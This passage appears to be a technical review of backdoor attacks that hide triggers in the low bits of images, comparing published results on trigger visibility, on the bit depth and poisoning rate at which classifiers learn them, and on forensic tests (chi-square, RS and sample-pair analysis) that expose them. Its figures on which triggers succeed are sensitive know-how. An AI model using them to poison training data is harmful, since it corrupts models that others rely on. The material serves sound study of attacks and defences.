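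Changes are easier to see in darker areas. At a pixel value of 64, one step changes the luminance by about 3.1%, so two-bit noise reaches 3.7% to 4.9% and one-bit noise 1.6% to 2.2%. That may help explain why Muhammad and colleagues describe the distortion above one bit as obvious, although this is their opinion of a single picture, a standard test portrait shown with different numbers of altered bits.

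This estimate is rough, partly because the experiment used noise with a bell-shaped distribution, which k-LSB noise only resembles. The screen also showed 25 pixels per degree, and on a sharper screen the grain is finer and harder to see. Real photographs also contain their own noise. *Masking of Gaussian Noise in Color Images* (Calvo, Latorre-Carmona and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 10,000 judgments of which of two colour patches was noisier. The noisier the patches already were, the bigger the difference had to be for people to notice it. A grainy photograph can therefore hide more bits than a clean computer-made picture.

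*HDR-VDP-2* (Mantiuk, Kim and colleagues) describes a model of vision that maps how likely an average observer is to notice a difference at each place in an image. Such a map would show a visible change in a patch of sky that a single average over the whole image hides.

### Tests with people

Backdoor researchers usually test whether a trigger is visible by asking people to tell altered images from genuine ones. In *WaNet* (2021), which hides its trigger by slightly warping the image, 40 people looked at 25 road-sign photographs from GTSRB mixed with 25 copies that carried the trigger. They first learned how the attack worked, then judged whether each image was genuine. The share of wrong answers, called the fooling rate, would be about 50% if everyone guessed. It was 28% overall and 38.6% on the images with the trigger.

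In *BppAttack*, Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022) report the test closest to k-LSB embedding. Their trigger rounds each colour value to one of 32 evenly spaced levels, reducing it from eight bits to five. Rounding alone can cause visible banding, so they also apply dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. They followed the WaNet procedure, again with 40 people and 25 road signs. The fooling rate was 49.4%, about what guessing would produce, compared with 30.9% for WaNet and 5.0% for a visible patch.

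This result suggests that people can miss errors about as large as those from replacing two or three bits, at least on small photographs of road signs. The levels are about 8.2 apart, so rounding alone has an expected MSE of 5.6, between the figures for k = 2 and k = 3. The result does not extend to k = 4, where the MSE is more than seven times that of rounding. Dithering adds some error but makes the noise finer, which helps to hide it, and k-LSB replacement does not include dithering.

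Other attacks have done well in different visibility tests. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people tried to find the one poisoned image in each group of five. They were wrong nearly 80% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. *Megatron* (2024) put the clean and poisoned versions side by side and asked volunteers to rate their similarity from 1 to 5. More than half of the poisoned images scored above 4.9. Neither attack uses LSB replacement, so these results don't show how visible an LSB trigger would be, but the same tests could be used on one.

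A side-by-side comparison is also stricter than most real inspections. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (2023) that nobody compares the poisoned image with its clean original during an attack. Without the original, a viewer may mistake faint grain for camera noise, even if the grain would stand out side by side.

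## How many hidden bits does a network need to learn the trigger?

The number of hidden bits a network needs varies. In published experiments, networks have learned a trigger that filled only half of the lowest bit plane but failed to learn others that used two planes. Whether a network learns the trigger depends on how many hidden bits each pixel value carries, how much of the image they cover, how many images are poisoned, and how the network is trained.

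### Text in one or two bit planes

Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, poisoned its training set, and then trained the classifier further. For MNIST they used a small network with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and two fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB road signs they used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. Before poisoning, the networks scored 99.5% on MNIST, 92.48% on CIFAR-10 and 95.31% on GTSRB.

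Each backdoor linked one source class to one target class, such as cats to trucks, and the attack success rate counts only test images from the source class. Li and colleagues tested all 90 pairs on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the 500-character "Apple" text. They report high success for every CIFAR-10 pair. The MNIST results varied more. In the worst case, only 68.22% of triggered 2s were classified as 6s, and clean accuracy fell to 96.19% for another pair. They attribute this to some pairs of digits lying further apart inside the pretrained network, which makes a shortcut between them harder to create. They expect a longer text to solve the problem but give no figures.

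The network learned a longer text much faster. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, it needed 300 epochs (passes through the training set) to learn a 200-character text, but only 11 to learn a 600-character one. The 200-character text fills only about half of the lowest bit plane, so one bit per value can be enough with a lot of training.

Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest poisoning rate that gave a high success rate. They found 4% on CIFAR-10, with 96.6% success, and 22% on GTSRB, with 95.11% success. Both poisoning rates are percentages of the source class. For CIFAR-10, 4% of one class is 200 images, or 0.4% of the whole training set. GTSRB classes vary in size, but for a class of 1,980 images, which they used in another experiment, 22% would be about 436 images, or 1.1% of the training set.

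False labels might cause some of these errors even without the hidden text. If enough stop signs carry the label "speed limit", a network could confuse the two. Li and colleagues tested this on GTSRB by changing the labels without embedding any text.

| Source and target | Success with payload | Success, labels only | Clean accuracy with payload | Clean accuracy, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
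| Stop to speed limit | 92.59% | 0% | 96.78% | 97.32% |
| Warning to stop | 98.89% | 2.05% | 97.26% | 97.53% |
| Speed limit to warning | 96.41% | 0% | 96.83% | 97.02% |

The false labels alone had almost no effect, so the network must have learned to respond to the text. Learning this lowered its accuracy on clean images by at most about half a percentage point.

One network can also learn many triggers. In another GTSRB experiment, Li and colleagues used a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, gave each of the 43 classes its own trigger, and poisoned 5% per class. The average attack success rate was 90.96%, and clean accuracy was 92.35%.

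Hidden text is harder to learn than a small visible pattern but can be easier than a single pixel. On MNIST, with 4 as the source and 7 as the target, the BadNets pattern took 5 epochs and the text took 20, both at a 10% poisoning rate within the class. The single bright pixel required 80 epochs and a 50% rate. All three reached success rates above 98%.

### Between two bits and three

Luo and colleagues varied k while keeping the size of their moving texture block fixed for each data set. The poisoned images made up 10% of the whole training set and all carried the same false label, "airplane" for CIFAR-10 and "Egyptian cat" for Tiny-ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 on each training set for 100 epochs.

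| k | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 SSIM | Tiny-ImageNet success | Tiny-ImageNet clean accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.82% | 80.11% | 0.9997 | 12.24% | 50.79% | 0.9995 |
| 2 | 9.12% | 78.87% | 0.9987 | 15.97% | 49.56% | 0.9983 |
| 3 | 98.16% | 91.72% | 0.9945 | 97.94% | 54.77% | 0.9962 |
| 4 | 99.38% | 93.17% | 0.9804 | 98.45% | 55.17% | 0.9871 |

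Attack success rises sharply from k = 2 to k = 3 on both data sets. The fourth bit adds only about one percentage point on CIFAR-10, and it accounts for most of the fall in SSIM.

Another experiment by Luo and colleagues shows that the number of hidden bits alone doesn't explain the results. They kept k at 4 and shrank the block. An 8×8 block, which covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image and holds 768 bits, still reached 92.40%. The 16×16 block at k = 1 also holds 768 bits but reached only 7.82%. Flipping a bit in the fourth plane changes a value by 8, while flipping one in the lowest plane changes it by 1, so the same number of bits can produce a far stronger trigger.

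The poisoning rate also has a threshold. These results are for k = 4, with rates counted over the whole set:

| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 success | Tiny-ImageNet success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.44% | 1.58% |
| 2% | 7.12% | 4.24% |
| 5% | 98.44% | 93.85% |
| 10% | 99.38% | 98.45% |

In Luo and colleagues' tests, the choice of target hardly changed the success rate, which varied by at most 0.02 points among the three targets tried on each data set.

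### What happens to poison that the network fails to learn

In the first of these tables, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 80% at k = 1 and 2, compared with 93.90% for a network trained without poison. This is odd because a fainter trigger should disturb the network less.

The likely reason is that poisoned images act as mislabelled data when the network can't learn the trigger. A poisoned photograph of a frog is then just a frog labelled "airplane". The network can fit it only by memorising it, which leads it to misclassify some other frogs.

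The published numbers allow a rough test of whether the network responds to the trigger. If it doesn't, it should call clean images "airplane" or "Egyptian cat" about as often as triggered ones, so the attack success rate also measures how often it mislabels clean images this way. On Tiny-ImageNet at k = 1, that rate is 12.24%. Losing that share of correct answers would lower the unpoisoned network's accuracy from 57.28% to 50.3%, close to the 50.79% that Luo and colleagues report for the poisoned network. At k = 2, the same calculation gives 48.1%, also close to the reported 49.56%.

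On CIFAR-10, stray "airplane" answers explain only about half of the loss in clean accuracy. The calculation gives 87.3% at k = 1 and 86.2% at k = 2, assuming that the success rate leaves out genuine airplanes, but the reported figures are about seven points lower. Memorising thousands of false labels may also have made the network worse at telling the other nine classes apart. The clean accuracy at poisoning rates of 1% and 2%, where the network also missed the trigger, would help to settle this, but Luo and colleagues published only the success rates.

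Weak visible triggers show a similar pattern. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, trained a ResNet with a square patch in the corner of the image and varied the patch's pixel value. On CIFAR-10, increasing the value from 15 to 30 raised attack success from 87% to 99% and clean accuracy from 90% to 93%. On MNIST, increasing it from 3 to 30 raised clean accuracy from 89% to 99%.

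False labels don't always lower clean accuracy this much. In the labels-only test by Li and colleagues, it stayed at about 97%, but the false labels affected only one class.

### Why the amount matters

Embedding changes a value by m − r, the payload minus the old low bits. The payload at each position never varies, so if the old low bits are random, the average change there is

m − (2^k − 1)/2

These averages form the faint, fixed brightness pattern that every triggered image shares. Whatever is left of the change varies from image to image and acts as noise. For a payload of random-looking bits, the root-mean-square size of the fixed pattern is

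P = √((4^k − 1) / 12)

| k | Size of the fixed pattern, P |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 4.6 |

The squares of these numbers are half of the expected mean squared error at each k. The other half is noise.

Half a step out of 255 is tiny, but a filter can add it up over many values. Suppose the filter multiplies each value by the fixed pattern at that position and sums the results. Over N values, the trigger raises this sum by about N × P². The picture itself also contributes to the sum, by an amount that varies from image to image with a standard deviation of about σ × P × √N, where σ is the spread of the pixel values and each value varies independently. The strength of the signal relative to the picture is therefore

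P × √N / σ

This ratio more than doubles when the number of bits per value goes from one to two, and exactly doubles when the embedding covers four times as much of the image.

The ratio also depends heavily on σ. With one bit embedded in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and an assumed σ of 60, roughly that of raw pixel values in photographs, the ratio is only 0.46, and a filter with its threshold halfway between clean and triggered images would be right 59% of the time. But neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a filter can predict each value from its neighbours and use only the prediction errors. If that reduces σ to 10, also an assumed figure, the ratio rises to 2.8 and the filter is right 92% of the time. With two bits per value, it would classify almost every image correctly.

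Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*, derive a similar rule for a different faint trigger. Theirs is a random pattern that raises some values by m and lowers others by m. Using raw pixel values, they find that a simple one-layer detector succeeds with probability

1 − Q((m/2) × √(M/C))

where M is the number of values in the pattern, C is the average squared pixel value, and Q is the share of a bell curve that lies beyond a given point.

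They then repeat each random element over a block of neighbouring pixels and conclude that this allows a much smaller m, 2.94 for CIFAR-10. This seems to be a mistake, because under their own assumption that pixels are independent, the picture's contribution grows along with the trigger's. Repetition therefore doesn't help, and the formula gives an m of about 19. In the experiment, an m of 4 was enough, with success rates between 95.3% and 97.6% for five random patterns on 5% of the training set. So real networks do much better than this simple detector, probably because they compare neighbouring pixels.

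A more general theory by Wang, Kundu and colleagues points to a similar conclusion. It covers any trigger that adds the same pattern to every image, so it applies to the average part of a k-LSB change. The backdoor's success depends on the share of poisoned data, the size and direction of the pattern, and the distribution of the clean data. For a pattern of a given size, the best direction is the one in which clean data vary least, because few clean images then resemble triggered ones. In a small simulation with two bell-shaped clouds of points, triggers in that direction caused the fewest failures.

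Photographs vary much more in overall brightness and large shapes than in fine grain. An LSB pattern is mostly fine grain, so it lies in a direction favourable to the attacker. According to the theory, an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed where clean images don't vary at all. The black corners of MNIST images come close to that case.

But the theory assumes a model flexible enough to use the pattern, and it doesn't predict how long the model must train to learn it. A single bright pixel in a dark corner of an MNIST image is a very clear signal, yet Li and colleagues still needed 80 epochs to train a network to recognize it. An LSB pattern is far fainter at each position, so each training step on it changes the weights only slightly.

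### Why did 1.3 planes work when two planes failed?

The two main LSB experiments seem to contradict each other. The network learned the 500-character text, which fills about 1.3 bit planes of a CIFAR-10 image, but it did not learn the texture block at k = 2, even though that block uses two planes.

Accounting for area removes much of the conflict, because the text covers the whole image and the block only a quarter of it. We can compare them by squaring the average change at each position and adding up the squares. The totals below are calculated, not measured, and assume that the cover's low bits are random. The texture block's exact payload is unpublished, so each of its ranges runs from the total for random bits to the total for all ones, the pattern that flat areas of the trigger picture produce. At k = 1, random bits and all ones give the same total.

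| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Values changed or checked | Total strength | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, k = 1 | 768 | 192 | 7.82% success |
| Text, 200 characters | 1,600 | 400 | Learned in 300 epochs |
| Block, k = 2 | 768 | 960–1,728 | 9.12% success |
| Text, 500 characters | 3,072 | 2,160 | 96.6% success |
| Text, 600 characters | 3,072 | 3,360 | Learned in 11 epochs |
| Block, k = 3 | 768 | 4,032–9,408 | 98.16% success |
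| Smaller 8×8 block, k = 4 | 192 | 4,080–10,800 | 92.40% success |
| Block, k = 4 | 768 | 16,320–43,200 | 99.38% success |

By this measure the 500-character text is stronger than the two-bit block, even though it uses fewer planes. The table also suggests why text length mattered so much. A 600-character text is three times as long as a 200-character one but more than eight times as strong, because the extra characters go into the second plane, where each flipped bit changes the pixel value more. The 200-character text is the only weak trigger that a network learned, and the network needed three times as many epochs as Luo and colleagues ran.

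Total strength can't be the whole explanation, though. On Tiny-ImageNet, the larger block at k = 2 has a strength of 2,940 to 5,292 by the same calculation. That is higher than the strength of the 500-character text on CIFAR-10, but the block's success rate was only 15.97%.

The gap is wider when measured by the number of poisoned images. Li and colleagues succeeded with 200, while Luo and colleagues, at a poisoning rate of 2%, used 1,000 with a much stronger four-bit trigger and reached 7.12%. Part of this difference comes from how each group counts. If the 1,000 images come evenly from the nine other classes, they make up only 2.2% of each class, and at the 5% rate that worked, the share is 5.6%. Li and colleagues needed 4%, which is between the two. Their network also had an easier task, since it only had to learn one exception, such as "cats with this pattern are trucks", while Luo and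 colleagues' network had to override nine classes.

Starting from a pretrained network may also make the trigger easier to learn. Such a network already classifies the clean images well, so most of the remaining loss comes from the poisoned ones, and training concentrates on them. Luo and colleagues do not describe starting from a pretrained network. However, earlier work by Liao and others, which Li and colleagues cite, is some evidence against this explanation. It used a faint additive pattern that was too hard for a pretrained network to memorise and worked only when the poison was present from the start of training.

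Luo and colleagues found that moving the block had a small effect at k = 4. A block in a fixed place reached 99.73% and settled after 18 epochs, compared with 99.38% and 25 epochs for one that moved. Moving the block could hurt more at k = 2, because the network has to find a much weaker signal among many possible positions, but they didn't run that comparison.

The content of the payload made little difference either, at least at four bits. Writing the top bits of the trigger picture directly, without converting it to a texture map, gave 98.43%. The repeated text may have one advantage, because its pattern recurs every 40 bits and a network's small sliding filters therefore pass over the same short sequence many times in each image.

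Data augmentation could explain some of the rest. Developers often shift or mirror training images at random, which moves a hidden pattern out of its usual place. Rotating or resizing the images averages neighbouring pixel values, which would blur patterns hidden in one or two bits before those hidden in more. Luo and colleagues say they kept augmentation the same throughout but don't list the operations, and Li and colleagues don't describe any.

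Neither group trained a network on the other's trigger. Testing the two-bit block across the whole image, in a fixed place, and with a pretrained network would show which of these differences matters most.

### A one-step change that training missed

In *A Backdoor Attack Scheme with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested a trigger that covers the whole image but changes no value by more than 1. A network trained on poisoned data in the ordinary way did not learn it.

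Their trigger depends on whether scaled pixel values are odd or even. A program divides each pixel value by 255, as image software usually does before training, multiplies it by 10,000 and drops the fraction. If the result is odd, the program raises or lowers the original value by 1 to make the result even. Nearly every value in a triggered image then gives an even result, compared with about half in a clean one. The scaling changes which pixel values count as even, so this method differs from setting the lowest bit to zero.

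Ma and colleagues added this trigger to 10% or 20% of the training images, changed their labels and trained an ordinary ResNet-18. The attack success rate fell during training.

Training had missed the trigger, but a few lines of fixed arithmetic could detect it. In their main experiment, Ma and colleagues built a counter for even values into the network by hand, with a direct connection from the input to one of the last layers. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81%. Overall accuracy fell to 73% when they put the trigger on all test images from one class, and to 41% when they put it on all test images from five classes. This is almost exactly what we would expect if the network got every triggered image wrong (81% × 0.9 ≈ 73% and 81% × 0.5 ≈ 41%).

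The fixed-pattern argument may explain this. "Apple" text raises pixel values at some positions and lowers them at others, always in the same arrangement, while the parity trigger has no fixed arrangement. By calculation, if odd and even results are equally common in clean images, about 78% of the parity trigger's changes go up and 22% go down, so it brightens every position by about 0.3 on average. A filter that adds up pixel values would respond to this as it would to a very slightly brighter photograph.

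The network would have to detect the evenness itself, which requires a response that switches on and off more than a hundred times as pixel values go from black to white. Networks are generally slow to learn functions that change so rapidly. LSB matching with a fixed payload is easier to learn, because its odd and even values do have a fixed arrangement.

A network can learn a trigger that never changes a pixel by more than 1. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022) describes one and reports almost perfect success with it. The parity trigger has the same maximum change, so the different results must come from where the changes fall or how the network was trained.

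### Larger images and other networks

A faint pattern can cover more pixels in a larger image. By the ratio derived above, enlarging the image from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels makes the signal seven times as strong relative to the picture, if the payload fills the image and σ stays the same. One bit per value in the large image would then give a ratio between those of three and four bits in the small one. A network might learn a one-bit trigger quite easily at that size, but the experiments on large images all use stronger triggers.

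The closest test is by Ahmadi, Chen and Lin (2024), whose paper *Securing AI Models Against Backdoor Attacks* describes an attack despite its title. They hid a picture of a stop sign in the last three bits (k = 3) of GTSRB images and labeled the poisoned images "stop". They don't say which bits of the picture they used, but their description of image hiding suggests the top ones. Less than 2% of the data was poisoned. The cover images were 100×100 or 224×224 pixels, and the hidden picture varied in size.

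| Hidden picture and cover (width in pixels) | Share of area | Four-convolution network | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | 25% | 62.00% | 90.60% | 88.30% |
| 60 in 100 | 36% | 60.93% | 93.56% | 95.90% |
| 75 in 100 | 56% | 61.76% | 92.53% | 95.40% |
| 100 in 100 | 100% | 81.33% | 90.06% | 91.60% |
| 100 in 224 | 20% | 92.63% | 95.63% | 97.93% |
| 150 in 224 | 45% | 92.10% | 95.33% | 98.03% |
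| 200 in 224 | 80% | 90.36% | 93.86% | 97.53% |

All three networks did better with larger covers, and the two deeper networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, did well even with small covers. Filling more of the cover didn't reliably help. A hidden picture 100 pixels wide worked better when it filled a fifth of a large cover than when it filled all of a small one, although the number of payload bits was the same.

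Enlarging the images may be part of the reason. The original road-sign photographs range from 15×15 to 250×250 pixels, so most must have been enlarged to reach 224×224. Enlarging makes neighbouring pixels more alike and leaves less natural grain to hide the payload, which lowers σ. A photograph taken at 224×224 or above might make the same trigger harder for the network to detect.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue that higher resolution makes images more vulnerable, since their formula allows a smaller m as M grows. For Belgian road signs resized to 224×224, the formula gives a minimum m of 0.12, but they used an m of 3 and reached success rates between 97.3% and 98.7%. A trigger that shifts values three steps up or down is stronger than the average pattern of a three-bit payload. Theirs was also made of 14×14-pixel blocks, much coarser than the pixel-by-pixel changes of LSB embedding, so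 the experiment doesn't test how faint a trigger in a large image can be.

The best evidence for larger photographs of many kinds comes from Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*. They attacked ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, with a separate noise pattern for each class. They used another network to generate patterns that push images towards their target classes, which an LSB payload does not do. With a PSNR of about 30 dB and two poisoned images per class (0.16% of the set), a ResNet-18 gave the attacker's label 72.0% of the time. This rose to 93.8% when 0.62% of the set was poisoned.

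When Lin and colleagues made the noise fainter, raising the PSNR from 26 to 34 dB, success fell. Fainter patterns are therefore harder to learn even in large images, and even when the patterns are designed to be easy to learn. Randomizing the four lowest bits of every value gives a PSNR of about 32 dB, which is within the range they tested, but randomizing only the lowest bit gives 51 dB, far above it.

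Results also vary with the type of network. Luo and colleagues repeated their four-bit attack with MobileNetV3-Large, a compact network, and reached 93.50% on CIFAR-10. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional design, they reached 95.83% on Tiny-ImageNet. Both figures are a few points below those for ResNet-18.

Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other, were harder to attack in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. With 0.16% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded 5.10% of the time on a vision transformer and 79.35% on ResNet-50. With 0.62% poisoned, the rates were 75.37% and 93.75%. Lin and colleagues designed the noise using a ResNet-18, and they attribute the gap to differences in how the two kinds of network represent images. An LSB payload isn't designed for any particular network, so it wouldn't have that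 disadvantage. But a transformer first combines all the values in a patch into one set of numbers, and none of these experiments tested whether a pattern that changes each value by one or two steps would survive that well enough to be learned.

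## Which forensic tests reveal the embedding in a single image?

An examiner can detect LSB replacement in a single image without the original. Plain text is the easiest payload to find because it leaves stripes in the lowest bit plane and a program can read it out. Detecting random-looking bits requires statistical tests, most of which rely on the fact that replacement only swaps values within fixed pairs. These tests are accurate on large photographs, but a 32×32 thumbnail has so few pixels that a random-looking payload must cover most of the image for the tests to distinguish it from chance.

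### Looking at the bit planes

The simplest test is to display the lowest bit plane as a black-and-white picture. Fridrich, Goljan and Du (2001), in *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images*, note that this plane has no easily recognisable structure in most images, so a random payload doesn't stand out. Areas of pure black or white are an exception. The background of a clean MNIST digit is solid black in all eight planes, so a payload shows up there as white specks.

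The "Apple" text used by Li and colleagues is much easier to spot because it repeats every 40 bits. In a 32×32 colour image, each row of the lowest plane is identical to the row five below it, whether the program writes the colours pixel by pixel or one channel at a time. If natural low bits are random, two 32-bit rows match by chance about one time in four billion.

The text also produces vertical stripes. Every ASCII code starts with a 0, and the code for every letter has a 1 as its second bit. The number of values in a row is a multiple of eight for either writing order, so these bits line up from row to row. In each channel's lowest plane, one column in eight is solid black and another is solid white. An examiner can also group the low bits into eights and look up the characters, which show the word "Apple" repeated if the writing order is right.

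The moving block used by Luo and colleagues has a different flaw. Its payload is the same in all three colour channels, so at every pixel in the block, the red, green and blue values have the same lowest four bits. If the low bits of a clean photograph were random, only one pixel in 256 would match in this way, or about four in a whole CIFAR-10 image. The block has 256 such pixels side by side. Pure grey pixels also have three equal values, so the examiner should count only pixels whose upper bits differ between channels.

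Belim and Vilkhovskiy (2019), in *Usage of analytic hierarchy process for steganographic inserts detection in images*, automate the inspection of bit planes. Their program examines the neighbours of each lowest bit and the two planes above it, then weighs the results to decide whether someone changed that bit. A map of the suspect pixels shows where the payload is. In their experiment, the program located rectangular payloads that filled less than 10% of the image, which they say common statistical tests miss. The error in position and size was at most five pixels, which is small in a photograph but nearly a third of the width of a 16-pixel block.

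### Counting pairs of values

LSB replacement at k = 1 can only swap pixel values within fixed pairs. For example, 138 can only become 139, and 139 can only become 138. The total number of pixels in each pair therefore stays the same, but a random payload evens out the two counts. Westfeld and Pfitzmann based the chi-square test on this effect.

Suppose the value 138 appears 90 times in an image and 139 appears 50 times. If half the values carry random payload bits, about a quarter of all the values change. About 22 of the 138s become 139 and about 12 of the 139s become 138, which leaves counts of roughly 80 and 60. If every value carries payload, the counts end up near 70 and 70.

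The test compares the count of each even value with the average for its pair. If n(2i) and n(2i+1) are the two counts, and e(i) is their average, the statistic is

χ² = sum over all pairs of (n(2i) − e(i))² / e(i)

| Share of values carrying payload | Count of 138 | Count of 139 | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 50 | 5.71 |
| Half | 80 | 60 | 1.43 |
| All | 70 | 70 | 0 |

A small total means the pairs are suspiciously even. As *Steganalysis* explains, the examiner converts the total into a probability using the chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are pairs. A probability near 1 indicates hidden data, and one near 0 indicates a clean image.

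The conversion is biased towards finding hidden data. Random payload bits contribute, by calculation, about half a unit per pair on average because the formula counts only the even values, whereas the chi-square distribution used for comparison averages about one. A clean image with a very smooth histogram can therefore test positive, since its neighbouring counts are already nearly equal.

The test works best when the examiner knows where the payload is. If it starts at the first pixel, as the "Apple" text does, the examiner can test the beginning of the image and then enlarge the sample step by step. For randomly scattered bits, Fridrich and colleagues say the test becomes useful only when the number of bits approaches the number of pixels. Westfeld's *Detecting Low Embedding Rates* improves the test by combining categories of colour values before applying it. This version detects about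 0.2 bits per pixel in colour images, which at k = 1 means that one colour value in fifteen carries a payload bit.

When a random payload replaces the k lowest bits of each value, with k greater than 1, it evens out the histogram counts within each block of 2^k values. For example, if the counts for values 136 to 143 fall steadily from 110 to 40, replacing the three lowest bits of every value in the image brings each count to about 75.

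| Value | 136 | 137 | 138 | 139 | 140 | 141 | 142 | 143 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 110 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| k = 1 | 105 | 105 | 85 | 85 | 65 | 65 | 45 | 45 |
| k = 2 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Embedding turns the histogram's smooth slope into steps, which become wider and higher with each extra bit. At k = 4, the histogram consists of 16 flat steps, each 16 values wide. An examiner can adapt the chi-square test by comparing each count with the average for its group of 2^k values.

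A picture payload may not produce flat steps in the histogram, because its bits aren't random. In the attack by Luo and colleagues, uniform areas of the trigger picture give a payload of 15. This raises the counts at pixel values 15, 31, 47 and every sixteenth value after that, so the histogram has regular spikes instead.

### When the payload is text

The chi-square test assumes that the payload has as many ones as zeros. The ASCII codes for the letters of "Apple" contain 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 ones, or 16 ones in 40 bits. When this text fills the lowest bit plane, about 60% of the pixels in each pair of values are even and 40% are odd.

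The pair that began with counts of 90 and 50 becomes 84 and 56. Its contribution to the statistic falls to 2.8, still well above the 0.5 expected from random bits. With many values per pair, the test can therefore classify the text as natural.

With the text embedded, even values outnumber odd ones in nearly every pair. In a clean photograph, even values outnumber odd ones where the histogram is falling, and odd values outnumber even ones where it is rising.

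Counting the ones in the lowest bit plane is enough to expose the embedded text. The first 3,072 bits of the text contain 1,228 ones. If the low bits of a natural image are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, a clean CIFAR-10 image has 1,536 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 27.7 (half the square root of 3,072). The text has 308 fewer ones than that average, a gap of about 11 standard deviations.

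Real images don't always meet those two conditions. If a fifth of an image's values are 0 (pure black) and the rest are balanced, the clean image also has 40% ones. The examiner can avoid this false alarm by leaving out values of 0, 1, 254 and 255. Low bits in smooth areas may also resemble their neighbours, which makes the count vary more from image to image. Even if the proportion of ones among the 3,072 bits varied as much as it would among 768 independent bits, the shortfall would still be about 5.5 standard deviations.

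### RS analysis

The chi-square test ignores where values lie in the image. RS analysis, which Fridrich and colleagues introduced, also uses the similarity of neighbouring pixels. The lowest bit plane looks random by itself, but it is related to the planes above it, and embedding weakens this relationship. RS analysis is named after "regular" and "singular" groups of pixels and has five steps.

1. Divide the image into small groups of neighbouring pixels, such as four in a row.
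2. Measure the roughness of each group by adding up the differences between neighbours, |x2 − x1| + |x3 − x2| + |x4 − x3|.
3. Flip the lowest bits of the two middle pixels, which swaps 138 with 139 and 140 with 141. Measure the roughness again. A group is regular if it became rougher and singular if it became smoother. The test ignores groups that stayed the same.
4. Return to the original values and repeat step 3 with a shifted flip, which swaps 137 with 138 and 139 with 140.
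5. Compare the numbers of regular and singular groups for the two flips.

A group with the values 138, 139, 139 and 138 has a roughness of 2. The ordinary flip changes the group to 138, 138, 138 and 138, which lowers the roughness to 0, so the group is singular for this flip. The shifted flip gives 138, 140, 140 and 138, which raises the roughness to 4, so the group is regular for that flip.

In a clean photograph, a small change usually makes a group rougher, so regular groups outnumber singular ones. The margin is about the same for ordinary and shifted flips, because a shifted flip is an ordinary flip applied to an image one step brighter, and that one step should not matter in a natural image.

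Embedding makes the two kinds of flip give different results. In a flat area of 138s, random payload bits produce a mixture of 138 and 139, as in the example. An ordinary flip smooths such groups as often as it roughens them, so its margin shrinks and reaches zero when the payload fills the plane. A shifted flip moves the values further apart, so its margin grows.

The two margins also give an estimate of the embedding rate. Let a be the margin for the ordinary flip and b the margin for the shifted one. The examiner then flips every lowest bit in the image and measures the margins again, as a′ and b′. The next step is to solve

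2(a′ + a)x² + (b − b′ − a′ − 3a)x + a − b = 0

and take the root closer to zero. The estimated embedding rate is p = x / (x − 1/2).

For example, if the margins are a = 24, b = 32, a′ = −24 and b′ = 48, all in percent of the groups, the squared term is zero and the equation becomes −64x − 8 = 0. Then x is −0.125 and p is 0.2, so about 20% of the values carry payload.

Fridrich and colleagues tested the method on 331 clean greyscale images of 250 by 350 pixels. The estimates, which should have been zero, had a standard deviation of 0.5% of the pixels. Estimates vary more for smaller, noisier and colour images. The method is also less accurate when the payload is concentrated in one part of the image, so Fridrich and colleagues suggest applying it to a window that slides across the image.

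They also tested files made with three commercial hiding programs. In a colour photograph of 1,024 by 744 pixels, a payload using 5% of the capacity changed about 2.5% of the lowest bits. The estimates for the three programs and three colour channels ranged from 2.4% to 2.9%. The estimates were less accurate for a scanned photograph of 422 by 296 pixels. They ranged from 10.3% to 13.8% when the payload had changed about 10% of the lowest bits, partly because the estimate was already about 2.5% before anything was hidden in the scan.

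From these tests, Fridrich and colleagues concluded that RS analysis can't detect payloads below 0.005 bits per pixel in high-quality images. *LSB Matching Steganalysis Based on Patterns of Pixel Differences and Random Embedding* gives a more cautious limit of 0.03. A trigger that fills the lowest bit plane uses one bit per value, far above either limit, but both limits come from images much larger than CIFAR-10 thumbnails.

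### Sample pairs analysis

*Detection of LSB Steganography via Sample Pair Analysis* (Dumitrescu, Wu and Wang, 2003) presents a similar test that needs only pairs of neighbouring values, and explains mathematically why RS analysis works.

The examiner sorts each pair of unequal values by the effect of flipping the second value's lowest bit. The pair belongs to group X if the flip would move the values further apart, and to group Y if it would bring them closer together. In a clean photograph, the two groups are about the same size.

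Embedding upsets this balance mainly in smooth areas. If two neighbours are both 138, a payload can change them to 138 and 139. The pair then joins group Y, because flipping the last bit of the second value would make them equal again. Group Y therefore grows while X shrinks.

The embedding rate p is the smaller root of

½C·p² + (2X − T)p + Y − X = 0

where X and Y are the sizes of the two groups, T is the total number of pairs, and C is the number of pairs whose values are equal or differ only in the last bit. The examiner can count all four in the suspect image.

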